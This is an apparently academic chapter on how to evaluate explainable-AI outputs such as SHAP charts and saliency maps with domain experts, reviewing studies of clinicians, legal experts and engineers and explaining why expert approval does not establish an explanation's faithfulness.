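The two wrong predictions yield 12 decisions at each stage. Suppose nine of the 12 are right at first, five after the prediction and six after the chart. The fall from nine to five suggests that nurses followed wrong advice. The rise to six is harder to interpret, because the chart may have alerted a nurse to the error or the extra minute may have been enough for her to reconsider. To find out, the hospital would need other nurses who saw the prediction and had the same extra time but no chart. The 12 decisions are also not independent, because they come from only six people and two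 patients.

Responses to the faulty charts are easier to interpret. If four of the six nurses mention the wrong heart rate, the team learns that most of this group compared the chart with the notes and that two may not have. If all six write approvingly about the chart with the swapped scores, they are not at fault, because they had no way to detect the swap. But the developers could not then cite the nurses' approval of the other charts as evidence that the scores on those charts were right.

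### Leading and neutral prompts

A badly worded question can undo much of this preparation. "Does the chart help you to see why this patient is at risk?" encourages participants to say yes. It also implies that the chart explains the patient's illness, when it only describes the model. The moderator can ask "What do you take from this chart, if anything?" so that participants can easily answer "nothing". Similarly, "Do you agree that breathing rate is the main factor here?" gives participants the interpretation that the moderator wanted to test, which "Which parts of the chart did you look at?" avoids. "Do you trust it more now?" suggests the direction of the change, so the moderator can instead ask "What, if anything, changed between your second and third answers?"

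Even experienced teams write leading questions. The EXPLAIN project's interview guide includes the question "What parts of the industrial process would benefit from system suggestions?", which presupposes that some parts would. It would be more neutral to ask operators to describe the last time they were unsure what to do and what they looked at to decide. Their answers might suggest a use for the model or show that they needed something else, such as a working sensor.

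People also tend to say yes when offered an explanation, because they see no downside to having one. Klünder cites earlier research that calls this the "why-not mentality". One way to counter it is to ask participants whether they would give up something else for the explanation. Nurses may well say yes to a SHAP chart, but if the facilitator asks whether they would give up the graph of the patient's temperature to make room for it, they have to compare its value with something they already use.

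According to EXPLAIN Project, operators often don't separate the model from the explanation as designers do. When asked "What do you think of it?", they may therefore give an opinion about the prediction that the team later reports as an opinion about the explanation. Asking about the prediction and the explanation separately avoids this confusion.

The guidebook also warns that plant operators tend to drift into discussing the industrial process, and it advises facilitators to steer them back. A facilitator can do this without dismissing what they said, for instance by asking how the faulty valve they just described affected their reading of the chart. When a participant asks whether an answer is right, replying "What makes you ask?" is safer than nodding, because the rest of the group will see the nod.

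### From recordings to findings

The analysis starts with a transcript that identifies every speaker. Kaur and colleagues generated theirs with speech-recognition software and corrected the errors by hand. This matters because a missing "not" can reverse someone's opinion. A transcript leaves out pointing, nodding and long silences, so a second researcher should take notes during the session. Sporsem and colleagues wrote 72 pages of notes from 73 hours of observation, partly because experts often cannot put their reasoning into words.

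Researchers then code the transcript by attaching short labels to passages so that they can find and compare similar ones. Some codes come from the team's initial questions and others from what participants say. Codes for the nurse session might include "takes the score for a clinical effect", "checks the chart against the notes" and "asks for missing information". Each code needs a written definition and an example. It also helps to code complaints about the scores separately from complaints about their presentation, because different people may have to fix them. *Explanation User Interfaces* likewise treats generating an explanation and presenting it as two stages.

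A second coder works through part of the material independently, to test whether the definitions are clear enough for someone else to apply. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders read 50 passages and each marks nine as misreadings of the score. They have six of these passages in common, and each marks three that the other does not. They agree on 44 of the 50, or 88 percent. But two people who each marked 18 percent of the passages at random would agree about 70 percent of the time, since $0.18^2 + 0.82^2 \approx 0.70$. Kappa is therefore only about 0.59. The coders should discuss the six disputed passages, sharpen the definition and try again on new material.

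Kaur and colleagues reported perfect agreement (kappa = 1) on whether survey participants had voiced suspicions, based on 12 percent of the data. Few participants voiced any, so the sample may have contained only a handful of positive cases. In Klünder's study, one engineer classified the needs and consulted another when in doubt, but agreement was not measured, so small differences between the categories are hard to trust.

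Two coders who hope for the same result can agree closely and still be biased, so ideally at least one of them had no part in building the system. In the cerebral-palsy study, two of the four authors were also participants, one of whom may benefit financially if the system reaches the market. The other two authors therefore collected and analysed the data alone. They disclosed the conflict and took their findings back to the clinicians and developers to correct misunderstandings.

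Coding breaks up the sequence of events. If a nurse distrusts a prediction, studies the chart and then changes her decision, a coder may record three unrelated labels. Sporsem and colleagues used narrative analysis instead, which involves keeping events in order and examining how one led to another. A workshop team can do both by writing a short history of each participant's decisions alongside the codes.

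Counts should separate the number of people who raised a point from the number of times it was mentioned. Suppose the transcript contains 14 complaints that the chart is crowded, 11 from one nurse and three from another, and five remarks from five different nurses that they would call the doctor whatever the chart showed. Crowding was mentioned nearly three times as often, but only two nurses raised it. The more serious problem, raised by five, is that the chart would not affect what most of the group did. Counting only distinct ideas hides how many people share each one. In Klünder's survey, one need came up 17 times, which a developer would want to know when deciding what to fix first.

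The report should also record dissent precisely. If four nurses said the chart was clear, one disagreed and one never spoke, the report should give all three numbers instead of "The nurses found the chart clear". It should explain the objection, since the lone dissenter may be the only person who noticed a real fault. If she wrote the objection privately and dropped it in the discussion, the report should include both facts.

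### The XALIGN evaluation

XALIGN, the display with the heat map and squares, shows several explanations of the same model side by side so that users can see where the explanations disagree. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues evaluated it in 2026 with three experts in separate think-aloud sessions. The model classified 2,148 cloud events by whether ice appeared in a weather simulation, in real observations or in both. Two of the experts were visualisation specialists who knew attribution methods. Only the third, who worked regularly with data from the simulation, was familiar with the subject.

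The sessions followed a sensible order. The researchers used a credit-risk dataset to teach the experts how to read the display, so the training revealed nothing about the weather data. They then introduced the weather data and set structured reading tasks, followed by open questions, ratings on a five-point scale and a debrief. Each expert attended alone, so none could adopt another's opinion.

All three experts strongly agreed that they would use the display with other datasets. They also agreed that they could identify the features driving a prediction, and that the display would help them avoid over-trusting a model. One agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction, and the other two were unsure. The expert on the weather data found it harder than the other two to connect the rules with the attribution scores.

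The last of these results is the most useful because it identifies a specific difficulty for the kind of scientist the tool is partly meant for. The participants also wanted to compare the three classes side by side. The researchers added a tab for this after the sessions but say they have not evaluated it. A formative evaluation is meant to find problems like these so that the design can be improved.

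The favourable ratings are much weaker evidence, as they would be from any panel this small. In their answer about over-trust, participants were predicting their own behaviour. To test that answer, the researchers would have had to show participants some wrong predictions from the model and record whether they followed them. The paper reports no planted faults, no judgements made before participants saw the model's predictions and no comparison with another display. It also doesn't explain how the researchers coded the interviews.

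Kathirgamanathan and colleagues describe their evaluation as closest to the application-grounded kind, because domain experts interpreted explanations of a real dataset. However, two of the three participants were not experts in that domain, and none had to make a decision that the researchers could score. The researchers call the study preliminary and propose a larger one with meteorologists. Each participant in the larger study could classify a set of events alone before seeing the model's answers, some of which could be wrong.

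## What professionals say when shown attribution outputs

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, cardiologists, legal experts and process engineers saw SHAP scores. The cardiologists mostly liked the scores, the legal experts disagreed with one another, and the engineers skipped them. None of the studies assessed participants' decisions, so they provide evidence only of how participants read the scores and how useful they found them.

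### Heart failure, credit and ore grinding

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German professionals (twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist) about a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Participants all saw the same patient's prediction with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals (changes to the blood values that would alter the predicted risk), and a rule, generated by the Anchors method, that used only two of the values. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each explanation, then asked about understanding, level of detail, usefulness and trust.

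The paper reports each count as a pair: the number of coded passages, then the number of participants they came from. The second number shows how widespread a view was. For example, the chart's layout received 17 favourable remarks, but from only 10 people. Ten of the 15 participants said that the SHAP chart matched their own clinical judgement (13|10). The standard questions did not ask about this, so the other five did not necessarily disagree. Fourteen said that the chart helped them understand the prediction (18|14), and 12 ranked SHAP first. Seven were unsure at some point what the values meant (11|7).

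These results come from one example of each explanation. One of the two interviewers had helped build the prototype, so some participants may have been reluctant to criticise it.

Legal experts were less impressed. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, contacted about thirty specialists in European data-protection law, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. The questionnaire asked participants to imagine being a bank's in-house legal adviser and to judge explanations meant for a customer whose loan the bank had refused. All nine saw a SHAP chart of the model's general behaviour, which they found uninformative about the customer's case. Eight also saw a SHAP chart of the individual decision, and their comments on it ranged from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". Two thought it might mislead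 readers, while another said it made the model understandable. Participants were evenly split on whether it would help a customer contest the refusal, but most thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair.

In the follow-up interviews, the interviewers first showed participants slides with the preliminary conclusions from the questionnaire, including that the explanations were hard to understand. The participants' agreement with this conclusion is therefore not independent evidence for it.

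The third study was about control software that recommends a pressure and roller speed for a machine that crushes ore between two rollers. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each change in the ore and the production targets had contributed to a new recommendation. A language model then turned the resulting scores into text for operators. Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine gave informal feedback. They found the explanations helpful and accurate overall, but consistently skipped the detailed breakdown of scores and looked for the recommendation. They also preferred rounded figures, such as 165 bar instead of 166.8.

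Experts who skip a breakdown have not checked it, so when they called the explanations accurate, they probably meant the general account of why the settings changed. The researchers have better evidence for the scores themselves, which closely matched those from a slower version of SHAP in 72 test comparisons.

### What the reactions are evidence of

Much of the praise for SHAP in the heart-failure study came from clinicians seeing what they already expected. One cardiologist said they would also have expected NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, to matter most. This is weak evidence that the chart is accurate, because any chart with NT-proBNP at the top would have received the same approval. Agreement was also more likely because two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, had checked before the interviews that the case and its explanations were clinically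 plausible.

People do not always find an explanation useful just because they recognise its content. Ten participants thought the two-value Anchors rule was too simple to add much (13|10), and the internist objected that it only restated what she or he already knew, although familiar content had counted in favour of the bar chart.

Surprise is often more informative, because it gives the developers something to investigate. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, one data scientist asked what was happening to the 37- and 38-year-olds, and the researchers had in fact planted a fault at age 38. But surprise is only a sign that something differs from what the person expected. The fault may lie in the data, the model, the explanation or the expectation itself, and even specialists can blame the wrong one. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 12 expert and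 11 novice data scientists exploring a model with SHAP. Several experts took problems with the data or the model as reasons to distrust SHAP, and only two attributed them correctly. A moderator can help by asking surprised participants what they had expected and leaving the diagnosis to someone who can examine the model.

When professionals ask for context, they show what information they need for their decisions. One of the heart-failure nurses wanted the SHAP chart to include normal ranges. A cardiologist said that the trend matters more than a single reading for several blood values, and another wanted to know how far the patient's risk had risen from its starting point.

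The request for normal ranges also suggests a possible misunderstanding. Clinicians usually compare a blood value with that of a healthy person, but a SHAP score compares the patient with the average of some reference data. In this study, 95 of the 173 observations used to build the model came from patients with decompensation. If the chart used the same data as its reference, an abnormal value could appear to lower the risk because it was better than average for this group. A clinician might then wrongly conclude that the value was healthy. Printing the normal range beside the bar would help, but the chart should also state what reference data the score uses.

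Indifference, such as the engineers' lack of interest in the score breakdown, suggests that an explanation does not help with what the person is trying to do at that moment. An operator has to set a pressure, and the recommendation provides one. Operators may still want reasons when a recommendation looks wrong, and the three experts were commenting on sample explanations rather than running a machine. Darm and colleagues responded by putting a one-sentence summary first and removing the raw SHAP values. They kept attributions in the text, such as a statement that a coarser product target alone accounted for about 3.5 bar of a pressure reduction. They plan a formal user study, which could test whether operators read the reasons in this form.

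Misreading is evidence about the display and how it was taught, and it can occur alongside any of the other reactions. According to Haas and colleagues, a short explanation cleared up the confusion about SHAP values. They could not confirm this, because their interviews covered participants' impressions and used no questions with right answers. Some confusion seems to have remained, since nine participants spoke favourably of what the SHAP chart conveyed about the prediction's accuracy (12|9). A clinician might doubt a prediction because its chart looks implausible, but the chart doesn't show how often the model is right.

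### Reading a score as a cause

One legal expert suspected that the general SHAP chart was misleading because moving money from a savings account to a checking account would not improve a customer's chance of getting a loan. The expert noticed that a customer could easily read a score as advice, although it describes only the model.

Clinicians noticed the same danger in the counterfactual table. It showed a lower predicted risk with a higher level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and a cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to give a transfusion wrongly. The internist pointed out that doctors cannot influence NT-proBNP directly. It is a sign of strain on the heart, so a lower value in the table reduces the predicted risk but doesn't correspond to any treatment.

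The paper reports these warnings only for the counterfactuals. When discussing SHAP, one cardiologist said they would take the chart into account when deciding on medication doses and would investigate problems such as anaemia. Low haemoglobin is itself a reason to investigate anaemia, and the SHAP score adds only that the model gave this value weight. A bar chart carries much the same risk as the table, but the risk is easier to overlook because the chart does not state a change that a doctor could object to.

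Some people want an explanation because they hope to change the outcome. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a framework for designing explanations, gives the example of an AI system that estimates house prices. A seller wants to know how to raise the value of her house, while an estate agent wants to know why the estimate differs from her own. An attribution can help the agent find the disagreement, but the kitchen's score does not show the seller what would happen if she replaced the kitchen.

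### Ignoring combinations

Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 lay people about four decisions in health, safety, finance and education, and asked them to select and sort cards showing different forms of explanation. Their framework separates feature attribution from feature interaction (how features act in combination), which an ordinary attribution chart does not show.

In the earlier example of a risk model with two features, the predicted risk is 0.60 and A's score is 0.30. If A were unknown, the risk would fall to 0.20, because losing A also removes the extra risk that the two features produce together. A reader might expect it to fall only to 0.30, by subtracting A's score from the predicted risk.

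Professionals are unlikely to raise this problem themselves, since nothing in the chart prompts them to. Haas and colleagues added codes for topics that participants brought up, including layout, reading time and conversations with patients, but none of these codes concerned combinations of blood values. Workshop organisers therefore have to test for this misreading, for example by asking participants what would happen to the prediction without a particular feature.

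Reading each bar alone is also misleading when two features overlap. Kaur and colleagues included education twice in their census data, under two names. A model can divide the importance of education between the two versions, so each looks less important than education is. Only three of the 11 data scientists they observed noticed a problem.

### Confusing the units

A SHAP score is in the units of the model's output, whatever the units of the feature. In the ore-grinding study, the target size of the crushed particles rose by 10 micrometres, and the score for the whole change was about −3.5 bar (the researchers altered the values for confidentiality). Someone who read that score as the effect of each additional micrometre would expect the pressure to fall by about 35 bar.

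After reading a tutorial, one of the experts whom Naqvi and colleagues observed was still unsure whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope.

The units are harder still when a model predicts a probability, because software often gives the scores in log-odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

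$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a score of −0.86 multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.86}$, or about 0.42. A probability of 50 percent before this contribution would fall to about 30 percent, and one of 10 percent would fall to about 4.5 percent. The bar is the same length in both cases, but the drop is 20 percentage points in the first and less than six in the second. A doctor who read −0.86 as a drop of 0.86 or 86 percentage points would be badly wrong in both cases.

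### Data scientists make similar mistakes

Technical training does not reliably prevent these errors. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood the score axis, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the correct answers in the data. One data scientist in the smaller observation study admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed the tool was showing them for a reason.

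The survey also tested whether people notice a false chart. About half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than participants who saw the true charts, but the two groups' ratings of how reasonable the explanations were did not differ significantly. One person who saw false SHAP charts wrote a plausible account of how education, marriage and full-time work indicated a high income.

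The results were somewhat better in the 2026 study by Naqvi and colleagues. Participants worked with data on passengers of the *Titanic*, read a SHAP tutorial and answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Novices averaged 80.9 percent and experts 74.2 percent. The gap is slightly smaller than its standard error of about seven points, so it may well be due to chance, but the experts showed no sign of an advantage. The experts were also no less confident, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.95 for novices. "Expert" is a relative term here, since all the participants were between 21 and 30 and the researchers grouped them mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge.

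These scores do not show that data scientists have become much better at reading SHAP since 2020. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than explaining an axis in one's own words, and participants could use other methods to find the answers. Their comments still contained familiar errors. Novices inferred causes from patterns in the charts, suggesting, for example, that older passengers died because their age kept them from reaching the lifeboats. One novice concluded from a chart that men had been more likely to survive, and another that women had. Women survived far more often, so the first novice probably read the chart backwards.

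Experts made different mistakes. They skimmed the charts, relied on their first impressions and often ignored SHAP when they did not understand how it worked. Their caution about SHAP protected them from some false interpretations, but it could also make them miss something the chart showed correctly.

### Complaints about the display and complaints about the content

Evaluators can sort complaints by whether a better drawing of the same explanation would resolve them. The nurse who wanted to see normal ranges was complaining about the display, since a designer can add reference lines without changing the model. The cardiologist wanted to see trends, but the researchers had trained the model on single laboratory results, so that complaint was about the model itself. If a designer added a trend line to the SHAP chart, clinicians might believe that the model had used it.

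The legal experts complained about both the display and the content of the explanations. Some wanted plain written text instead of a plot. In two of the interviews, experts argued strongly that an explanation should also include a justification, meaning the reasons why the bank may lawfully decide as it did. SHAP can show that a customer's account balance affected the prediction, but not why the bank is entitled to use it. One expert observed that most of the explanations did not contain the kinds of argument a person would want to make. Better wording would not supply the missing reasons, which have to come from the bank.

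This may also explain why the legal experts' answers barely changed when the model had wrongly classified a reliable customer as high risk. One participant said they needed to know how the model worked regardless of the result. That is a sensible legal position, but it doesn't show whether any of the explanations would help a customer or an adviser discover that a refusal was a mistake.

Adding text can solve some problems with the display. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, combined SHAP charts with generated text that explained the features and their units. In a preliminary evaluation, users found this easier to understand than the charts alone. During development, however, the language model sometimes confused the average prediction with the individual's prediction, so the researchers had to add definitions to its instructions. A reader who relies on the text because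 the chart is hard to understand would be unlikely to catch such an error.

Cardiologists probably do tend to prefer charts, lawyers text and engineers instructions. Cardiologists work with blood values every day and have little time for each patient, and one said that a bar chart was much faster to grasp than a set of numbers. Lawyers need reasons they can argue about, and engineers need settings for a machine. But opinions also varied within a profession, and two participants in the heart-failure study ranked the unpopular Anchors rule first.

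The studies also gave participants different tasks. The cardiologists judged a chart for their own use after an interviewer had explained it. The legal experts worked from a written description and judged whether an average bank customer would understand the explanation. When the heart-failure interviews turned to conversations with patients, SHAP received much less support, with four participants commenting favourably and two unfavourably. To find out how much of the difference is due to profession, researchers would have to give cardiologists and legal experts the same introduction and ask both to judge an explanation for the same reader.

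## When experts approve an explanation because it matches what they believe

Most of the heart-failure clinicians said that the SHAP chart matched their own judgement. As Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, researchers often take this kind of match as a sign that an explanation is accurate. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts know which features matter in a case.
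2. A good model uses those features.
3. An explanation that shows the features experts expect is therefore an accurate account of the model.

Both premises are reasonable, and both are sometimes false. Even when they are true, the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Why recognition does not establish accuracy

Experts may know less about which features matter than developers assume. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *DiagnosticIQ*, a test of whether language models can diagnose faults in building equipment such as chillers and air handling units. They also gave 40 of its questions to nine engineering practitioners. Each question listed sensor conditions and four possible causes, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The practitioners averaged 45 percent, and the four who had worked with chillers or air handling units did no better, at 41.9 percent. None of the nine chose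 the official answer on 12 of the questions, although the engineers who wrote the underlying rules had rated all 12 as entry-level. Those engineers had specialist certifications that the practitioners lacked, so the result is weak evidence about the best specialists, but a workshop could easily recruit people like these nine.

Accurate models don't always use the features that experts would. The classifier that relied on snow would score well on any set of photographs in which snow was correlated with the type of animal. A model might also use a valid sign of disease that doctors have not yet noticed.

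The conclusion does not follow. Experts will recognise the features in an explanation if the model uses the features they expect and the explanation is faithful, but an explanation can also show familiar features for other reasons. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it. A map from Guided Backpropagation can still highlight the husky, because the method partly reconstructs the input image. Adebayo and colleagues found that this method's maps did not change when they randomised the model's weights.

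The table shows what an expert on dogs would see in each combination of model and map.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning:** the model uses the animal | The map highlights the animal. The expert approves and is right about both the model and the map. | The map highlights the snow. The expert objects and may blame a good model. |
| **Unsound reasoning:** the model uses the snow | The map highlights the snow. The expert objects and has found a real fault in the model. | The map highlights the animal. The expert approves of a bad model and a false map. |

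When a saliency map highlights the animal in an image, an expert cannot tell whether the model works properly and the map shows what it relied on, or whether the model is faulty and the map misrepresents it. Objections are just as ambiguous, but they usually lead someone to investigate, while approval rarely does. The combination most likely to go unnoticed is therefore a faulty model with a map that matches what experts expect.

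### How approval can favour the worse method

Suppose experts approve 90 percent of the explanations that show the features they expect, and 10 percent of the rest. The model really uses the expected features in 70 percent of cases. A perfectly faithful method then earns an approval rate of

$$0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.66$$

A second method always displays the features experts expect, regardless of which ones the model used. It gets 90 percent approval, although it misdescribes the model in 30 percent of cases. A team that chose by approval would choose this second method.

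The same experts provide useful information about the model with only one of the two methods. With the method that gives faithful explanations, they approve 66 out of 100, and the model did use the expected features in 63 of those. Approval therefore raises the probability of sound reasoning from 70 percent to about 95 percent. With the other method, they approve 90 out of 100, and the model used the expected features in 63 of those, so the probability stays at 70 percent.

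The second method would also hide a decline in the model. If an update caused the model to use the expected features in 40 percent of cases instead of 70 percent, approval of the faithful method would fall to 42 percent, while approval of the second method would stay at 90 percent.

This example assumes that experts respond only to the features they are shown. But they might notice something else that shows an explanation is false, or take into account a warning that it is unreliable. Han and colleagues tested how much difference such a warning makes.

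### Doctors, students and butterflies

Han and colleagues gave 22 computer science students and 22 doctors three image tasks: telling male monarch butterflies from females, monarchs from viceroys (a similar species), and pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught only the students to tell the sexes apart, but taught both groups to tell the species apart. They taught neither group to read the X-rays, which doctors should have learned to do at medical school. Each group was therefore knowledgeable in some tasks and not in others, which makes it easier to separate the effect of knowledge from other differences between doctors and students.

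Each task had four images. Participants first classified the image themselves, then saw a saliency map and an F-score from 0 to 1, which represented the map's faithfulness. Han and colleagues define the F-score as the share of slightly altered versions of the input for which the explanation's simple approximation of the model gives about the same output as the model. The four images covered every combination of a plausible or implausible map with a high or low F-score. Participants then imagined advising a company or regulator and chose a response from "recommend the model" (2 points) to "reject the model" (−2). The researchers told them that each image came from a different model and that every model was 97 percent accurate.

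The researchers made up the models, drawing the maps in Adobe Illustrator and assigning extreme F-scores, such as 0.05 or 0.95. This let them control plausibility and faithfulness precisely, which they could not have done with real explanations.

The table gives the average change in trust for two of the tasks. Asterisks mark the results that Han and colleagues counted as statistically significant.

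| Task and group | Effect of a plausible map, high F-score | Effect of a plausible map, low F-score | Effect of a high F-score, plausible map | Effect of a high F-score, implausible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| X-rays, students | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Butterfly sex, students (taught) | 1.5* | 1.05* | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Butterfly sex, doctors (not taught) | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.8* |

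When the doctors looked at X-rays, their trust depended on how plausible the map was. The same was true of the students once they had learned to tell male butterflies from females. In the species task, which both groups had been taught, a plausible map raised trust by between 0.95 and 1.63 points, and the F-score had almost no effect. Comments from both groups fit these results. One doctor said they had considered "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", while a student said they had used the F-score for the lungs because they didn't know whether the map was right.

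Trusting a plausible map more can be reasonable. If the F-score is high and the map highlights the wrong part of the lung, the model probably did use the wrong part, and a doctor should reject it. The clearest evidence of bias comes from the maps with low F-scores. A score of 0.05 means that the map reveals almost nothing about the model, so the highlighted area shouldn't affect a doctor's rating. Yet doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher when the map was plausible.

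On average, doctors also rated a model with a plausible map and a low F-score about one point higher than a model with an implausible map and a high F-score (1.81 minus 0.82, or 1.11 minus 0.11). The map's plausibility counted for more than the F-score, even though the F-scores gave doctors reason to doubt the plausible map and believe the implausible one. That may be defensible for someone deciding whether to recommend a model, but it means that a high rating is not enough to show that the explanation is sound.

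### How much the experiment supports

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on plausibility and laypeople on faithfulness, but the evidence for the claim about experts is much stronger. Only one of the four tests of whether laypeople responded to faithfulness was significant, and the laypeople in that test were doctors looking at butterflies. Students looking at X-rays responded little to either the map or the F-score.

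Doctors probably also gave some weight to faithfulness when the map looked right, though less than they gave to plausibility. With plausible maps, a high F-score raised their trust by 0.82 points (p = 0.0026). That would normally count as significant, but the researchers ran 36 tests and divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36 to avoid false positives. The result narrowly missed this stricter threshold of about 0.0014. The paper prints the threshold as 0.0001, but the results marked with asterisks fit the larger number.

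The description of the laypeople is also hard to reconcile with the results. According to the paper, the analysis included only laypeople who had classified all four images incorrectly. Someone guessing between two answers would get all four wrong one time in 16, so a group of 22 should contain one or two such people. Yet the students' averages for the X-rays (0.23, 0, 0.32 and 0.09) fit a group of 22, and no smaller group could have produced all four. The researchers probably used a looser filter than they describe, or allowed an answer such as "don't know". This matters less for the experts, whom the researchers selected for classifying all four images correctly.

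Each combination of map and F-score appeared on only one image per task, so an oddity in that image could have affected the ratings. The more important limit is that participants received faithfulness as a number, with instructions on how to read it. Practitioners in a workshop usually see only the map or chart, so they would have even less reason to distinguish a faithful explanation from a plausible one, and the study may understate the problem. It is also troubling that the doctors responded this way to a survey, with no colleague or moderator present to influence them.

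### Rationales from language models

Language models can explain their answers in prose, which gives experts more to check than a heat map does. De Silva and colleagues asked five experts to rate 27 explanations ("rationales") of answers to questions about equipment faults. The experts scored the accuracy of the knowledge and its relevance to a technician's work from 0 to 10. Most scores were favourable, but agreement between pairs of experts was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.22 to 0.28. The paper calls this "moderate", but describes a kappa of 0.40 among the nine practitioners as only "fair".

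One rationale that received a 10 concerned a chiller that was switched off but had drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. It gave as a possible cause an oil heater, which keeps the lubricant at the right thickness while the machine is idle. Another rationale received a 2, although the answer it supported was officially correct. It cited a pump's steady motor output as a sign of normal operation, but the expert pointed out that the motor should have been changing speed, so the steadiness was a symptom of the fault. A crowd worker would almost certainly have missed this mistake, and the low score shows that experts do more than approve any fluent text.

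The experts judged whether the rationale made sense for the equipment. A separate test examined whether models responded to the conditions at all. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in the questions, so that "above" became "below", and added the option "None of the above". In the chiller example, the reversed question would describe a machine that was off and using less than 5 kilowatts, which gives no reason to suspect the oil heater. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model on the original questions, still chose the original answer 63 percent of the time and "None of the above" only 21 percent of the time. All eight models tested chose "None of the above" on at most 24 percent of the questions.

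The paper doesn't establish that the experts approved the reasoning of a model that ignored the conditions. Mistral Large wrote the rationales they rated, and it was not among the eight models in the reversal test. Two smaller models from the same company chose the original answer about half the time, so Mistral Large may well have the same weakness.

The reversal test isn't a perfect measure of reasoning either. A reversed condition can leave some causes possible, since a faulty sensor may read too low as easily as too high. De Silva and colleagues checked the reversed questions by hand, but some models may have been reluctant to choose "None of the above". A better test of the experts would be to show them rationales that the same model wrote for the original and reversed questions. They would probably catch some of the failures because they could compare the text with the sensor conditions,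 which they can't do with a SHAP score.

### When agreement with experts is worth having

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) treat agreement with experts, which they call expert alignment, as a goal separate from faithfulness. They argue that doctors, astronomers and psychologists need reasoning they can check against the principles of their field. For example, two models might both predict a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One explanation is that the patient is 37 and looks distressed, and the other is that the patient has a temperature of 102°F and a fast heart rate. A doctor can do more with the second explanation, even if neither describes what its model computed.

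To measure this, Havaldar and colleagues worked with ten experts on lists of criteria for seven tasks. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 increases the risk of rapid deterioration. A language model splits an explanation into separate claims, discards any that the patient's data do not support, and compares the rest with the criteria. A claim scores 1 if it fully agrees with a criterion, 0.5 if it partially agrees, and 0 if it agrees with none or was discarded. The explanation's score is the average, so an explanation with two claims in full agreement, one in partial agreement, one that agrees with no criterion and one discarded would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5, or 0.5.

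The six language models tested mostly scored between 0.63 and 0.91 in cosmology and psychology, but rarely above 0.55 on sepsis. The scores were not consistently related to whether the models' answers were correct, which is a further reason to doubt that an accurate model will give the same reasons as an expert. A language model's account of its reasoning can be unfaithful, so these results aren't direct evidence of which features the models used. Checking a claim against the patient's data can confirm that the patient had a fever, but not that the fever affected the prediction.

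Disagreement can also be useful, as Havaldar and colleagues argue, because an explanation that experts don't recognise may reveal that the model relies on a spurious feature. Expert opinion is one of the best ways to find such faults. But a team first needs grounds for thinking the explanation is faithful, or it may spend weeks repairing a model when only the explanation was wrong.

The way the criteria were written raises the same issue on a smaller scale. An AI research tool drafted the lists from the scientific literature, and the experts removed, added and refined items. They left about 90 percent of the drafted criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been very good, or the experts may have accepted items that looked reasonable but they would not have listed themselves. Asking them to write their own lists before seeing the drafts would have helped to show which was the case.

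### Establishing faithfulness first

A team should test whether an explanation is faithful before asking experts whether they recognise the content. The experts' answers are then evidence about the model, as in the example where approval raised the probability of sound reasoning from 70 to 95 percent. Wang and colleagues describe deletion tests as a response to the husky problem, because covering the husky would barely change the prediction.

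No explanation is likely to pass the tests perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that explanations are approximations, so they must lose some information, and critics can nearly always find a case where one is wrong. They argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a range of inputs. For a workshop, this means running the tests on the kind of cases participants will see. A method that is reliable for clear cases of pneumonia may be much less reliable for the borderline cases that doctors most want to discuss.

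### Planting false explanations

The team can also measure how much its experts' approval depends on plausibility. Kaur and colleagues ran a simple version of this test in their survey by showing charts with rearranged feature names. A workshop can go further by varying plausibility and truth separately, as Han and colleagues did, but without giving participants a faithfulness score.

The team needs some true explanations that experts will expect and some that they will find odd. It can get the odd ones by building a second model to rely on something irrelevant, such as which hospital took the scan. Both models should be simple enough for the team to calculate each feature's contribution exactly, for instance by adding up points. Otherwise, the "true" explanations might be wrong. The team then makes false explanations by swapping the two models' charts.

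Suppose ten experts each judge 16 charts, four of each type, and say whether each chart is an accurate account of the model. The results might look like this:

| | Expected features | Unexpected features |
|---|---|---|
| **True explanation** | 36 of 40 approved | 6 of 40 approved |
| **False explanation** | 35 of 40 approved | 5 of 40 approved |

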